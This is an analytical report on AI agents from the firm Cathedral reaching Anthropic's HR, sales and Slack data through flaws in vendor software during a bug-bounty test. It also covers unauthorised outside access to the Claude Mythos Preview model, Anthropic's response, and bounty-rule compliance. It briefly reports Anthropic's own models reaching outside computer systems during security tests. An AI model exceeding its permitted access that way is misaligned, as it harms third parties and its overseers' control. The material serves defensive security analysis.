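Settings also control who can approve a new integration. Microsoft found that, from mid-2025, attackers phoned employees, pretended to be from the IT department, and talked them through approving a malicious application that looked like a genuine Salesforce tool. Once an employee approved it, Salesforce issued the attackers a token, so they didn't need to steal one. A company that lets only a few trained administrators approve connections is harder to trick this way.

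A vendor can make the same sort of mistake in an environment it runs for a customer, who may not be able to see the settings. In three incidents, Anthropic's models got into real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

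The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, does not fit neatly into any of these patterns. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model the same day and had used it regularly since.

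The group's route to the model depended on two outside companies. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, which gave the group a start, according to Fortune (2026). The group then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* (2026) attributes the incident to poor access controls in a vendor relationship. That is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor an outside investigator appears to have published a full account of the cause. If the explanation is right, only the vendor and Anthropic could have seen or fixed the weakness. Their defences may have failed to detect the group that gained access because it entered where people were expected to be using the model.

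The evidence is thinner than for the token thefts. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, plus documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the claim that the group did not use the model for hacking rests on that person's word. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said there was no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment. On 23 April Fortune was still repeating Bloomberg's statement that the group had access. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, says Anthropic reported that it had revoked the access.

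Anthropic is the only known victim, and nobody has reported that the group saw customers' data. The incident still matters for judging the Cathedral test because it shows that outsiders can reach Anthropic's models, as well as its office records, through a vendor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, though, and no account suggests that the group copied any weights.

### How the Cathedral test compares

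In all of these cases, as in the Cathedral test, outsiders reached a well-defended company through a less well-defended one. OpenAI said that nobody had breached its systems, Cloudflare said that its services and infrastructure were intact, and Anthropic says that its models and source code were out of reach. Companies have an incentive to say such things, but the claims are believable because a sales tool's token opens sales records. It shouldn't open the systems that train a model unless somebody has connected the two or left a key to the training systems in the sales records.

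凤凰网 reports that the flawed products in the Cathedral test also had other users. In the token thefts, attackers went from one of a vendor's many customers to the next. Cathedral is not reported to have entered any customer's systems except Anthropic's.

The causes are much harder to compare. The attackers of Salesloft and Klue began with access to a GitHub account or token, and Mixpanel's attackers began by deceiving someone with a text message. Nobody knows how the Gainsight thefts began. No published account of these four thefts gives a flaw in the vendor's product as the starting point, whereas Cathedral and Anthropic both say that flaws in third-party software let the agents in. The flaws that Rapid7 found in Gainsight Assist are more similar, but there is no sign that anyone used them against a customer. The earlier thefts therefore show what can happen once someone is inside a vendor's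 product, but they don't help much to explain how Cathedral got there.

These cases have no equivalent to Cathedral's 12 hours either, which covers a search for a way in. The attacker who stole data from Drift's customers copied Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes, but that time covers only the copying, and the attacker had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier. The amounts taken aren't comparable, because thieves copy as much as they can and Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

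A fairer comparison is how long the misuse lasted before the people affected knew about it.

| Case | Earliest known misuse | Who learned of it, and when | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 9 August 2025, at Cloudflare | Cloudflare, 23 August | 14 |
| Gainsight | 22 October 2025 | Gainsight, 19 November | 28 |
| Mixpanel | 8 November 2025 | OpenAI, which received the data on 25 November | 17 |
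| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | The public, 21 April | 14 |
| Klue | 11 June 2026 | Klue's customers, 13 June | 2 |

The intervals are approximate. The attack on Mixpanel must have begun by 8 November, when the company detected it, and OpenAI knew of an investigation before it received the data. Anthropic may have known about the Mythos Preview group before Bloomberg's report.

Anthropic says its own monitoring was the first to catch some of the activity in the Cathedral case. If so, Anthropic did better than Cloudflare, which learned of its loss from Salesforce and Salesloft. But Anthropic has not said how long the agents had been inside by then.

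## What did the agents reach, and how was the access closed?

Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts of what data the agents reached have surprisingly little in common, though they don't contradict each other.

| Kind of data | Cathedral's draft report, as reported | Anthropic's statements, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Reached | Not mentioned |
| Salary and job-offer details | Reached | Not mentioned, but HR systems confirmed |
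| Slack messages about advanced models | Reached | Not mentioned |
| Business contacts at customers and partners | Not mentioned | Some reached |
| Basic user account records | Not mentioned | Some reached |
| Users' conversations with Claude | No claim | Not reached |
| Source code | No claim | Not reached |
| Model weights | No claim | Not reached |

No outlet reports Anthropic confirming or denying any of the three items on Cathedral's list. The claim about salaries is easy to believe because Anthropic admits that outsiders got into HR systems. The claim about Slack messages is harder to assess because a messaging service is not obviously a sales, HR or IT system, though a company might count it as IT. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating, and if the messages had been untouched, it would have been natural for the company to say so.

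The reports that the agents reached contacts and account records come only from Anthropic's side. These are probably the most reliable items in the table, because a company has no reason to invent a loss of its customers' details. "Basic user account records" could mean staff logins in an IT system or the accounts of people who use Claude, and neither Yildirim nor 凤凰网 says which.

Reports also differ on Anthropic's denial about source code. Yildirim reports that Anthropic ruled out access to source code in general, while 凤凰网 reports that it ruled out access only to the code of its AI systems, in which case the agents could still have reached the code of an office tool, for example. The difference may just come from translation.

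Neither company has published a count of records or people. Anthropic says the agents got into a "limited set" of systems, but a single HR system may hold a file on every employee. The absence of a public breach notice is also weak evidence that the agents reached little data, because American state laws on such notices mostly concern items like Social Security and bank account numbers. HR systems often contain both, but nobody has reported that the agents reached those numbers.

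### What the data would be worth

Meeting transcripts would probably interest a spy most. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Yildirim writes that investigators are exploring whether the engineer wanted to pass information to the Saudi government. Someone with access to a company's transcripts can search what was said in its meetings without having to plant a device. But a sales call is much less useful to a foreign intelligence service than a meeting about research plans, and it isn't public which kind the agents reached. A criminal might threaten to publish the transcripts or look for unpublished financial figures, which were especially valuable in the weeks before Anthropic's share offering.

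A rival company could use salary and job-offer details to work out how much to offer a researcher it wanted to hire. An intelligence officer could use them to find potential informants among staff who had reason to feel underpaid. A criminal could most easily use them for fraud. Someone who has just accepted a job expects emails from HR asking for bank details, and a forged one that gives the right salary is convincing.

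Business contacts are less secret, and many are on business cards. The whole list is more valuable because it shows who deals with Anthropic at each customer, and therefore who might pay a false invoice. It would also show a spy which organisations are customers. The thieves in the Klue case took mostly this sort of data and demanded money for it.

Account records that contain only names and email addresses have similar uses. Access to the IT systems could be more serious, because such systems often hold device lists, help requests and details of who can use what, which would help an intruder plan further steps. Cathedral is not reported to have taken any such step.

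### Messages about a model and the model itself

A Slack message about a model might reveal how well it performs, when Anthropic plans to release it or which training method worked, but reading the message doesn't let anyone run the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, train away its safeguards and keep using it whatever Anthropic does afterwards.

The messages could still be valuable. A rival needs chips, data and skilled staff to use a training method, but one that already has these might save months by learning which of ten approaches worked. Yildirim reports that officials in Washington fear Chinese hackers could use Anthropic's trade secrets to replicate its models and perhaps surpass them. According to 凤凰网, Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, had taken part in a government exercise at the Pentagon on what would happen if a foreign power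 obtained the research of Silicon Valley's leading AI labs.

Nobody has described these messages in detail, so it is impossible to say how much they would have helped a rival. A message "discussing" an advanced model could contain details of a training method or only a complaint that the new model is slow.

In 凤凰网's retelling, the senior administration official who spoke to the Post described Anthropic as controlling something close to nuclear weapons material. The comparison makes some sense for model weights, but neither company reports that the agents reached any. Cathedral's draft also goes beyond its findings when it warns that flaws in ordinary business software can compromise the "infrastructure" of the most advanced organisations. Most readers would take that to include the computers that train and run AI models, but the data Cathedral lists comes from office systems.

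A message can lead to the model itself if someone has pasted a password or an access token into it. Anthropic had made that route harder before Cathedral reported its findings. In early September, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* that the company had reduced standing access to the systems holding model weights and customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in force even when nobody needs it, so anyone who steals an employee's login gets it too. Anthropic had also begun to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for an intruder who reaches the weights to send out such large files. These measures make Anthropic's denial more plausible but don't prove it.

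### How Anthropic shut the agents out

Anthropic is the only source for its response. It says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. It closed the exposed routes and switched off the affected software until the vendors had confirmed fixes. It also told federal officials, but when it did so is not clear from the coverage.

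In the statement that Tangermann quotes, "the same day" could refer to the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If Anthropic cut off access on the day of the alert, its own defences stopped the agents. If it did so on the day of the report, the alert had not been enough, and the agents lost their access because Cathedral admitted what had happened, which a criminal would not have done. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the dates of the alert and the cutoff.

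"Some" is also vague. It could mean nearly everything the agents did or a single odd login. It could also refer to the days Cathedral spent attacking Anthropic's own software, where a company's monitoring is usually strongest. In that case, the agents might have gone through the third-party software without setting off any alarm. Anthropic mentions the alert together with the cutting off of access, which suggests that the alert concerned the access, but its wording doesn't rule out that this access went undetected. An alert also doesn't mean that anyone understood what was happening. A company with a bug bounty sees a lot of probing by outsiders, and staff may reasonably treat most of it as routine.

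Switching the software off was a strong step, since sales or HR staff presumably had to work without it for a while. How well this protected the data depends on where the data was stored. If the agents were using a product's integrations to reach data held elsewhere, cutting those connections would have stopped them. If the data was on the vendor's own computers, it could have stayed exposed until the vendor fixed the flaw, even if nobody at Anthropic was using the product.

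The repairs were fairly quick. Cathedral says it disclosed its findings in October, and by the 26th Anthropic said the software was back in use. The vendors therefore confirmed their fixes at most 25 days after Cathedral's report, within the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply to serious flaws from 2027. But only the vendors have confirmed the fixes, and nobody has reported that Anthropic or Cathedral tested the repaired software before it went back into use.

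Closing the routes also had no effect on data that Cathedral had already seen. The public accounts don't cover whether it kept copies or deleted them. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. If that is true, Anthropic would have to rely on its own logs and the vendors' to work out what Cathedral had read.

The coverage doesn't name the federal officials Anthropic told. Cathedral's report was also circulating in the government, according to 凤凰网, so officials may have had accounts from two companies with opposite interests. The administration official's reported alarm fits Cathedral's account better than Anthropic's.

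### What "no evidence" of other intruders means

Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone except Cathedral exploited the flaws. How reassuring that is depends on the logs. Anthropic may be able to read the logs of any system that an intruder reached through an integration. For data on a vendor's own computers, Anthropic relies on what the vendor recorded, how long the vendor kept the records and how carefully it searched them.

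How much reassurance a clean search gives depends on how much of the time the flaws existed is covered by the logs. As an invented example, suppose that, before anyone checks, there is a 10% chance that another intruder used the flaws, and that a search would find nine out of ten intrusions in the period the logs cover. If the logs cover the whole time the flaws existed, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they cover only the last quarter of that time, and an intrusion was equally likely to have happened at any point in it, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%.

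Neither Anthropic nor the vendors have said how long the flaws existed or how far back the logs go. The logs may not go back far enough. Gainsight's logs covered one year, but the stolen tokens were at least two years old. Anthropic's assurance is also of limited use to the vendors' other customers, because Anthropic can't normally see those customers' logs. An intruder could have used the same flaws against another company without Anthropic finding out.

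### The share prospectus

Anthropic filed the public version of its prospectus on 26 October, less than four weeks after the earliest date Cathedral could have reported its findings. American law requires a prospectus to include the facts a reasonable investor would consider important. Anthropic might have decided that the findings didn't qualify because the test was limited and the problems were already fixed. But Cathedral described the findings as a matter of national security, which would be a reason to include them.

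Press coverage doesn't establish whether the prospectus mentions the test. The risk section is 93 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and a news article can cover only a few of the risks, so a sentence about an outside researcher reaching business systems could easily go unreported.

The filing does disclose other security incidents. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) describes incidents in which four AI models accessed external systems during security tests. In those incidents, Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computers, whereas Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems. A mention of "security incidents" in a summary of the prospectus therefore does not necessarily include the Cathedral test.

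Anthropic filed its first amendment on 2 November, a week after the Post's story, and could again have added the test. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amendment as mainly an update of the financial statements. The new risk language it highlights is about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. The amended accounts also cover deals and corporate actions from October, but a test that cost the company little would not normally appear there.

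The prospectus and its amendments are public, so a full-text search would show whether they mention the test. If they don't, that would be weak evidence of concealment, because the Post had published the story more than three weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November.

### The November security update

At the end of November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. The only account of this update appears to be a short EconoTimes article, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which does not connect the work to Cathedral's test.

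Anthropic's own version of the update is hard to trace. In early December, the company's *Security* page, which lists its security announcements, had no entry dated between 8 October and 2 December and none about the Cathedral test. This doesn't prove that Anthropic never published its version, because the page also omits the company's 31 August post about its security changes.

The timing makes it doubtful that the 18,000 fixes were a response to the test. EconoTimes separately reports that Anthropic has found 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and that 629 of these flaws have confirmed repairs. Anthropic (2026) published the same figures on a public dashboard on 2 November, so at least part of the update was four weeks old when EconoTimes reported it. Many of the internal fixes may also date from before Cathedral's report. The article doesn't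 give the period they cover or their severity. An "issue" could be a serious hole or an outdated component that no attacker could have used.

The fixes were also in Anthropic's internal systems, not in the vendors' software that let the agents in. Some of the 18,000 fixes may have tightened the permissions Anthropic gives to vendors' products, but EconoTimes doesn't break the number down. Repairs can be slow when they depend on someone else. In the open-source tally, only about one in eight of the reported flaws were confirmed as fixed, though the vendors in the Cathedral case did much better.

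The restricted clusters protect Anthropic's models, which the agents are not reported to have reached. The clusters look more like a continuation of the work Anthropic announced in August, after its own models got into outsiders' systems, than a response to strangers reading its sales and HR data.

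## Which security weaknesses did the test bring to light?

Cathedral and Anthropic agree that flaws in vendors' products gave outsiders a way to reach Anthropic's business data. The other weaknesses people have named are judgements about that fact or additions to it. Alex Stamos, the expert who read the draft report for the Post, thinks Anthropic managed its vendors poorly. Cathedral thinks America's defences have fallen behind its attackers. Some coverage also cites a former employee's remark about Slack, though the remark probably had little to do with software security.

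### The draft report's diagnosis

According to 凤凰网, Cathedral concludes in the draft that weaknesses in ordinary enterprise software are enough to endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that this should be a warning to American companies. It also sees a serious gap between new attack abilities and existing defences.

There is good evidence for the point about ordinary software, at least for business data. Few companies have more technical talent than Anthropic, yet flaws in everyday administrative and sales products let outsiders into its HR systems.

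One test can't show that attackers have pulled ahead, though. Cathedral would also need to roughly estimate how the same products would have held up against older methods. If a competent human tester could have found the flaws in a week, the products were insecure even against those methods, and the agents only found the flaws sooner. The thieves who robbed Salesloft's and Klue's customers relied on stolen tokens, which is not a new method.

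Le Monde Informatique points out that an attacker who automates the search still needs exploitable flaws and access rights. Repairing the flaws or withdrawing the rights therefore makes a defender safer, however capable the attacker's AI is.

None of the retellings reports that the draft cites broad permissions, old tokens or poor logs as causes, and nobody has said that Cathedral found them. It is reasonable to ask about them here because they are common causes of similar incidents.

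### Stamos on Anthropic's vendors

In 凤凰网's paraphrase, Stamos also called managing outside suppliers a hard problem, though one that Anthropic could have handled better.

Tangermann writes that "experts" see a "glaring security gap" in how AI developers manage third-party software providers, but the fuller accounts name only one expert. He criticised Anthropic in particular, and his more general comment was about every company that connects outside applications to its systems, not just AI developers.

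Managing vendors includes choosing them, questioning them, limiting what their products can reach and monitoring what those products do. It is unclear from the retellings which of these Stamos thought Anthropic had done badly. The failure was in purchasing if Anthropic picked a careless vendor, but in its own settings if it gave a careful vendor's product far too much access. In the second case, a flaw in another vendor's product could do the same damage.

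Stamos's employer, Cognition, uses Anthropic's models in its coding tools, so it has reason to want Anthropic to be secure and to stay on good terms with it. The two companies also compete, because Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. These interests conflict, and none of them seems a strong enough reason to dismiss such a moderate opinion as biased. Hindsight is probably the bigger problem. Anyone who reads a step-by-step account of a successful attack will find places where the victim could have stopped it, and some of those would have been hard to spot beforehand.

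### Coxon's remark about Slack

According to 凤凰网, former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon had criticised the company's reliance on conventional business software, but the original statement gives little support for that reading. If 凤凰网 is right, an insider warned about this sort of weakness weeks before the Post's story.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He announced his resignation in a thread on the social network X on Tuesday 8 September. Coverage from that week consistently gives his first name as Jacob. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reprinted much of the thread. The reprinted text includes one mention of Slack, in a passage about companies racing to build AI that improves itself, where Coxon calls joining that race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

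Here, Slack stands for a private company's decision-making, and the reprinted posts don't mention vendors, permissions or flaws in business software. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reads the argument as an objection to private companies making this decision alone.

Coxon may have criticised Anthropic's software somewhere else. 凤凰网 mentions that criticism alongside the X thread, without clearly saying that one came from the other. But it seems more likely that somebody took the line about Slack literally. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview the day after the resignation, contains no complaint about business software either. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

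Coxon would in any case have been a limited witness on this subject. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report, refers to three years at "the lab", but that period covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios, and worked in research, not security. He could have usefully described what staff discussed on Slack, since nobody else has, but he was less well placed to judge how securely Anthropic had set Slack up. He did give up money to speak out, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

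Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, but two of its researchers replied publicly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as agreeing that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. Neither, as quoted, mentions Slack or business software, perhaps because nobody at Anthropic thought that Coxon had raised the subject.

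### What Anthropic had told other companies to do

On 10 April 2026, about six months before Cathedral reported its findings, Anthropic published security advice for other organisations, *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. The advice is a useful yardstick because the company says it is based on Anthropic's own findings and practices. Anthropic predicted that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of software flaws that had gone unnoticed, possibly for years, and chain them into working attacks.

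The brief advice on vendors is that companies should ask their suppliers how they are preparing for faster attacks and whether they are scanning their own code. Stamos's criticism may mean that Anthropic fell short on this point, but it isn't public whether Anthropic asked its own vendors these questions. The answers might not have helped much, because a vendor could truthfully say that it scans its code and still have missed the flaws that Cathedral's agents found.

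Much of the remaining advice fits this kind of attack badly:

- Anthropic recommends repairing internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an attack method becoming available. A customer can't repair software that runs on the vendor's computers.
- It recommends an inventory of every internet-facing machine and service in the company's own systems. A list like that could be complete and still leave out a recruiting tool that holds the company's job offers.
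- It recommends letting an AI agent attack the company from outside, with no passwords and no view of the code. This is close to what Cathedral did, but the exercise covers the company's own perimeter, and the vendor's computers are outside it.
- It recommends allowing access to sensitive internal tools only from verified employee devices. An integration is a program on somebody else's machine.

A company could therefore follow most of the advice and remain open to a flaw in its sales software. The section on designing for a breach is more relevant. In it, Anthropic tells companies to assume that attackers will get in somewhere and to limit what they can reach, for instance with short-lived tokens that permit only a few actions. It also warns that measures which only make an attack tedious are much less effective against an attacker that isn't deterred by tedium. Tedium may have protected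 business software for years. Few people would have spent time attacking a little-known sales tool with a clumsy interface, but an agent can work through it.

Anthropic recommends that organisations without a security team buy managed services instead of running software themselves, because the provider then fixes the flaws. The same reasoning applies to large companies that have a security team, including Anthropic. If Anthropic built and ran its own HR system, it would have no outside vendor, but its engineers would have to find and fix every flaw while also protecting the models.

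### The general standard for vendor risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known American guidance on this subject, which is voluntary for private companies. The 2024 version of its Cybersecurity Framework asks companies to know who their suppliers are, rank them by importance, check them before signing a contract, and write security requirements into the contract. It also asks companies to monitor the risk throughout the relationship, include suppliers in their incident plans, and plan for the end of the contract.

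Only the part about incidents is visible in the Cathedral case. The quick repairs suggest that Anthropic could reach the right people at its vendors and get them to act. The other steps would be recorded in contracts and internal files, which outsiders haven't seen. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic met accepted standards.

Ranking suppliers by importance is sensible advice, since no company can examine them all equally. But an AI company that ranks them by how close they are to its model weights could still be exposed. The cloud provider that stores the weights would come first, and the maker of the recruiting tool would be near the bottom. That maker would get a questionnaire once a year, although its tool may hold the pay of every researcher the company has tried to hire.

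### Anthropic's own security commitments

Anthropic's main public safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous the model could be. In May 2025 the company began applying a stricter security standard under that policy, starting with Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect model weights from theft by most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Its rules on third parties cover partners that run Anthropic's models on their own computers, not companies that supply HR software.

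A business system matters under a standard like this mainly if an intruder could use it as a step towards the weights. Nobody reports that Cathedral's agents used one this way, so the test isn't evidence that Anthropic broke the 2025 standard. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the 2025 wording may not match all its current obligations. The emphasis seems to have stayed the same, though. The changes Anthropic announced in August 2026 were for systems holding weights and customer data, and the restricted clusters reported in November were for sensitive models.

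Research secrets are more sensitive than ordinary office data, but staff may explain a training method in the same chat tool they use to arrange lunch. A security standard built around model weights does little to protect that message.

### The usual remedies

Security specialists recommend much the same measures after most incidents of this kind.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
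| An inventory of integrations | Forgotten connections that still have access | Staff time, again and again as teams adopt new tools |
| Narrow permissions | A product that can read far more than it needs | Lost features; some products won't work without full access |
| Short-lived tokens | Old tokens that still open data years later | Connections that expire and interrupt work |
| Less data kept with vendors | Records on computers the customer doesn't control | Lost history, and conflicts with duties to keep records |
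| Logs from vendors | Intrusions that nobody notices or can measure | Fees, storage and people to read the logs |
| Sensitive discussion moved elsewhere | Secrets in a chat tool that other products can read | Slower work, and another system to maintain |

The public facts don't prove that Anthropic lacked any of these, though they say more about some than about others.

An inventory of integrations probably wouldn't have stopped the agents. Inventories are most useful for finding connections that a company no longer needs, and Anthropic evidently still needed the affected software, since it switched the software back on after the repairs. Anthropic was also able to find and disable the right products once it knew about the flaws. It may, however, have forgotten integrations elsewhere.

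It is harder to judge whether the permissions were too broad. If a single product gave the agents access to everything they reached, Anthropic had almost certainly given that product too much access. If several products were involved and each exposed only the data it needed for its job, the permissions may have been as narrow as the products allowed. Anthropic or Cathedral could largely settle this by publishing the number of products involved, without naming them.

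No public evidence shows that the test involved tokens. The earlier thefts suggest that short token lifetimes solve only part of the problem. A strict 90-day limit would have made all the old Gainsight tokens useless, but it would not have helped at Klue, where the attacker took tokens in current use. Services can also refuse tokens sent from anywhere except the vendor's own computers. That would help in many cases, but an attacker who controls those computers can bypass this restriction.

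Keeping less data with vendors would limit the loss even if every other defence failed. A company that deletes meeting transcripts after 90 days instead of two years leaves about an eighth as many for a thief to find. Some data has to be kept longer. Payroll needs current salaries, American employers generally have to keep hiring records for at least a year, and companies involved in lawsuits must preserve documents that may be relevant. Nobody has said how old the transcripts and job offers in the Cathedral case were.

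Anthropic said its monitoring caught some of the activity, so it had logs of some kind, though perhaps only of its own systems. In April, it advised security teams to first measure how long an intruder goes unnoticed and how much of the company their monitoring covers. It has published neither figure for this test. Together, the two figures would show fairly well whether Anthropic could see enough of what happened in its vendors' software.

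The strongest evidence of a security gap concerns sensitive discussions. If Cathedral's account is right, staff had discussed advanced models in parts of Slack that a flaw in third-party software could expose. But nobody has said how secret those discussions were, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the agents reached them.

If all research talk moved to a separate tool, researchers would lose time switching between systems, and some would drift back to Slack because their colleagues are there. A less disruptive measure is to keep Slack and stop other products from reading the channels where researchers talk. This would protect those channels from a flaw in a note-taking assistant, for example, but not from a flaw in Slack.

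### Can a customer test its vendors' code?

One could reply to Stamos that no customer can fully test the software it buys, though no account reports Anthropic making this argument. A customer usually can't see the vendor's code, and it needs the vendor's permission before attacking a live service. The vendor may also change the product soon after the test.

The amount of work is also a problem. Suppose a company has 200 vendors, and a thorough test of one product takes two people two weeks. Testing each product once a year would take 800 person-weeks, or about 17 people doing nothing else. They would still miss some flaws, and an attacker needs to find only one that is useful.

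This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a flaw proves that Anthropic was negligent, but a weaker one to Stamos, who said only that Anthropic could have done better. Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours to find a path through these products, so a fairly short search could find at least some of the flaws. If an AI agent can do in half a day what takes two people two weeks, testing the 20 most important vendors becomes practical, provided they agree.

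Anthropic was also better placed than most customers to get its vendors' products scanned. It makes some of the best models for this work, and since April it had been offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defence. It could have asked its main vendors for permission to scan their products, or helped them do it themselves. A large vendor is unlikely to give a small company that permission, but a customer as prominent as Anthropic has some bargaining power. Anthropic may have done this already, and the agents may have found weaknesses that the scans missed.

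Even a customer that can't inspect a product has some say in what the product may read and how long the vendor keeps the data. Anthropic's responsibility is clearest here. It could not have guaranteed that its vendors' code was free of flaws, but it chose how much of its data they could access, and it has not said how it made that choice.

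## Did the test keep to the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty?

The test probably didn't keep to all of the rules, judging by the newest public version, from May 2026. It forbids researchers from reading communications and requires them to wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling outsiders about a flaw. Cathedral's agents reached Slack messages, and its draft report reached the government and the Washington Post. But Anthropic isn't reported to have complained about either. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did, and too little is public to judge that accusation.

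### What Anthropic accuses Cathedral of

The retellings word the charge against Cathedral in three ways. Yildirim writes that Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Chowdhary writes that it did not disclose all of its testing. 凤凰网 says that Cathedral broke the rules and that it had undisclosed activity inside Anthropic's systems, which could be two separate complaints.

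The wording matters because the May rules don't require testers to report everything they did. Anthropic asks for steps that let its staff reproduce each flaw, and requires researchers who reach data by accident to report that too. The charge has a clear basis if Cathedral left out data that its agents had reached, but very little basis if it left out only failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, which Chowdhary's wording would cover.

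Cathedral's report to Anthropic may have left out some of the data the agents reached. Anthropic says they reached business contacts and account records, and press accounts of Cathedral's draft mention neither. But reporters may have skipped the duller items, and the draft may differ from the report Cathedral filed.

Cathedral's statement that it kept its access to data to the "absolute minimum" doesn't rebut the accusation, because a tester can read very little and still fail to report some of it. The phrase probably comes from the draft, since Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment, and Cathedral may have written the draft before it knew of the accusation.

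Anthropic may be able to check the charge from its logs. It runs the bounty through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and the May rules require researchers to label their requests with their HackerOne username. If Cathedral's agents did this, Anthropic can compare the labelled requests with Cathedral's report. The labels would also make Anthropic's early detection of the test less impressive, because criminals don't label their traffic. If the agents left the label off, they broke a rule that nobody has mentioned.

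### Which rules applied in October

Anthropic also had an older disclosure programme on HackerOne, but closed it to new reports on 7 May and sent researchers to the bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). Chowdhary calls the scheme a "vulnerability disclosure program", but this is probably loose wording, because Cathedral must have reported through the bounty unless Anthropic reopened the old programme.

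The bounty rules of 7 May were still in place on 13 June. No later version is known, but Anthropic reserves the right to change the rules at any time and may have done so before October. Changes made after Cathedral's report would not apply to it, because the policy in force when a researcher discloses a flaw continues to cover that flaw.

Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy may also have applied. In June, the company's web file that tells researchers where to send reports still named it as the governing policy, and the page on Anthropic's voluntary commitments listed it as one of several ways to report problems. In early December, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which is mainly about flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, still referred outside researchers to the policy. If the policy and the bug bounty's rules differ, it isn't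 clear which takes precedence.

### The rules on data

The table applies the main rules of the May text to what is public.

| Rule | Public facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Provide a working proof of the flaw | Anthropic confirmed the access, and says the vendors confirmed fixes | Apparently met |
| Exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it | The agents reached several kinds of data; the number of flaws is unknown | Cannot be judged |
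| Avoid the content of communications, except by accident | The agents reached Slack messages and meeting transcripts | Probably broken |
| Keep no data | Neither company has said | Cannot be judged |
| Report any data reached | Anthropic says Cathedral's disclosure was incomplete | Cannot be judged |
| Wait for written confirmation before telling others | Officials and the Post had seen the draft; nobody reports a confirmation | Probably broken |

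Only the reporting rule clearly matches the accusation Anthropic reportedly made. The other doubts come from comparing the bounty's rules with the news coverage, and Anthropic may know facts that would remove them.

Whether Cathedral exploited the flaws too far depends on how many there were. If a single flaw exposed salaries, job offers, transcripts and messages, one salary record would have proved it, and looking at anything more went beyond the minimum. If a different flaw exposed each kind of data, Cathedral had a reason to look at all four. The rules also let researchers combine flaws in one report to "demonstrate impact", which gives testers some room to find out what they can reach. Cathedral based its minimum on best practice in security research, which may be looser than Anthropic's rule.

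The rule on communications is harder for Cathedral to satisfy. Its draft describes some of the Slack messages as discussing advanced AI models, so a person or an agent must have seen at least part of them, or perhaps the channel names. This is hard to call an accident because the agents were looking for routes to sensitive information. But an agent could have opened a message while checking whether a route worked, before anyone at Cathedral could stop it. The rules cover reports written by AI but not testing by AI agents, and it is unclear whether an agent's unplanned step counts as an accident.

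Cathedral could also argue that the rule protects only data on "Anthropic's systems", and that the Slack messages are on another company's computers. This is a weak defence, because it would let a researcher who got into those computers read as much as they liked.

The test may have broken other rules too, though Anthropic isn't reported to have raised them. The bounty bans attacks that would compromise anyone else's account, and the agents may have done that if they got in with an employee's login or access token. It also bans tools that generate a lot of traffic, which several agents probing for days might have done, though nobody has reported any disruption.

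The last rule requires researchers to test for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to Anthropic. Cathedral's reported wish to highlight the security problems of American AI developers is a second purpose. But a strict reading would also exclude anyone who hoped to earn a reward or a reputation, and Anthropic offers to pay researchers and credit them by name, so it can hardly mean the rule that literally.

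### Telling the government and the press

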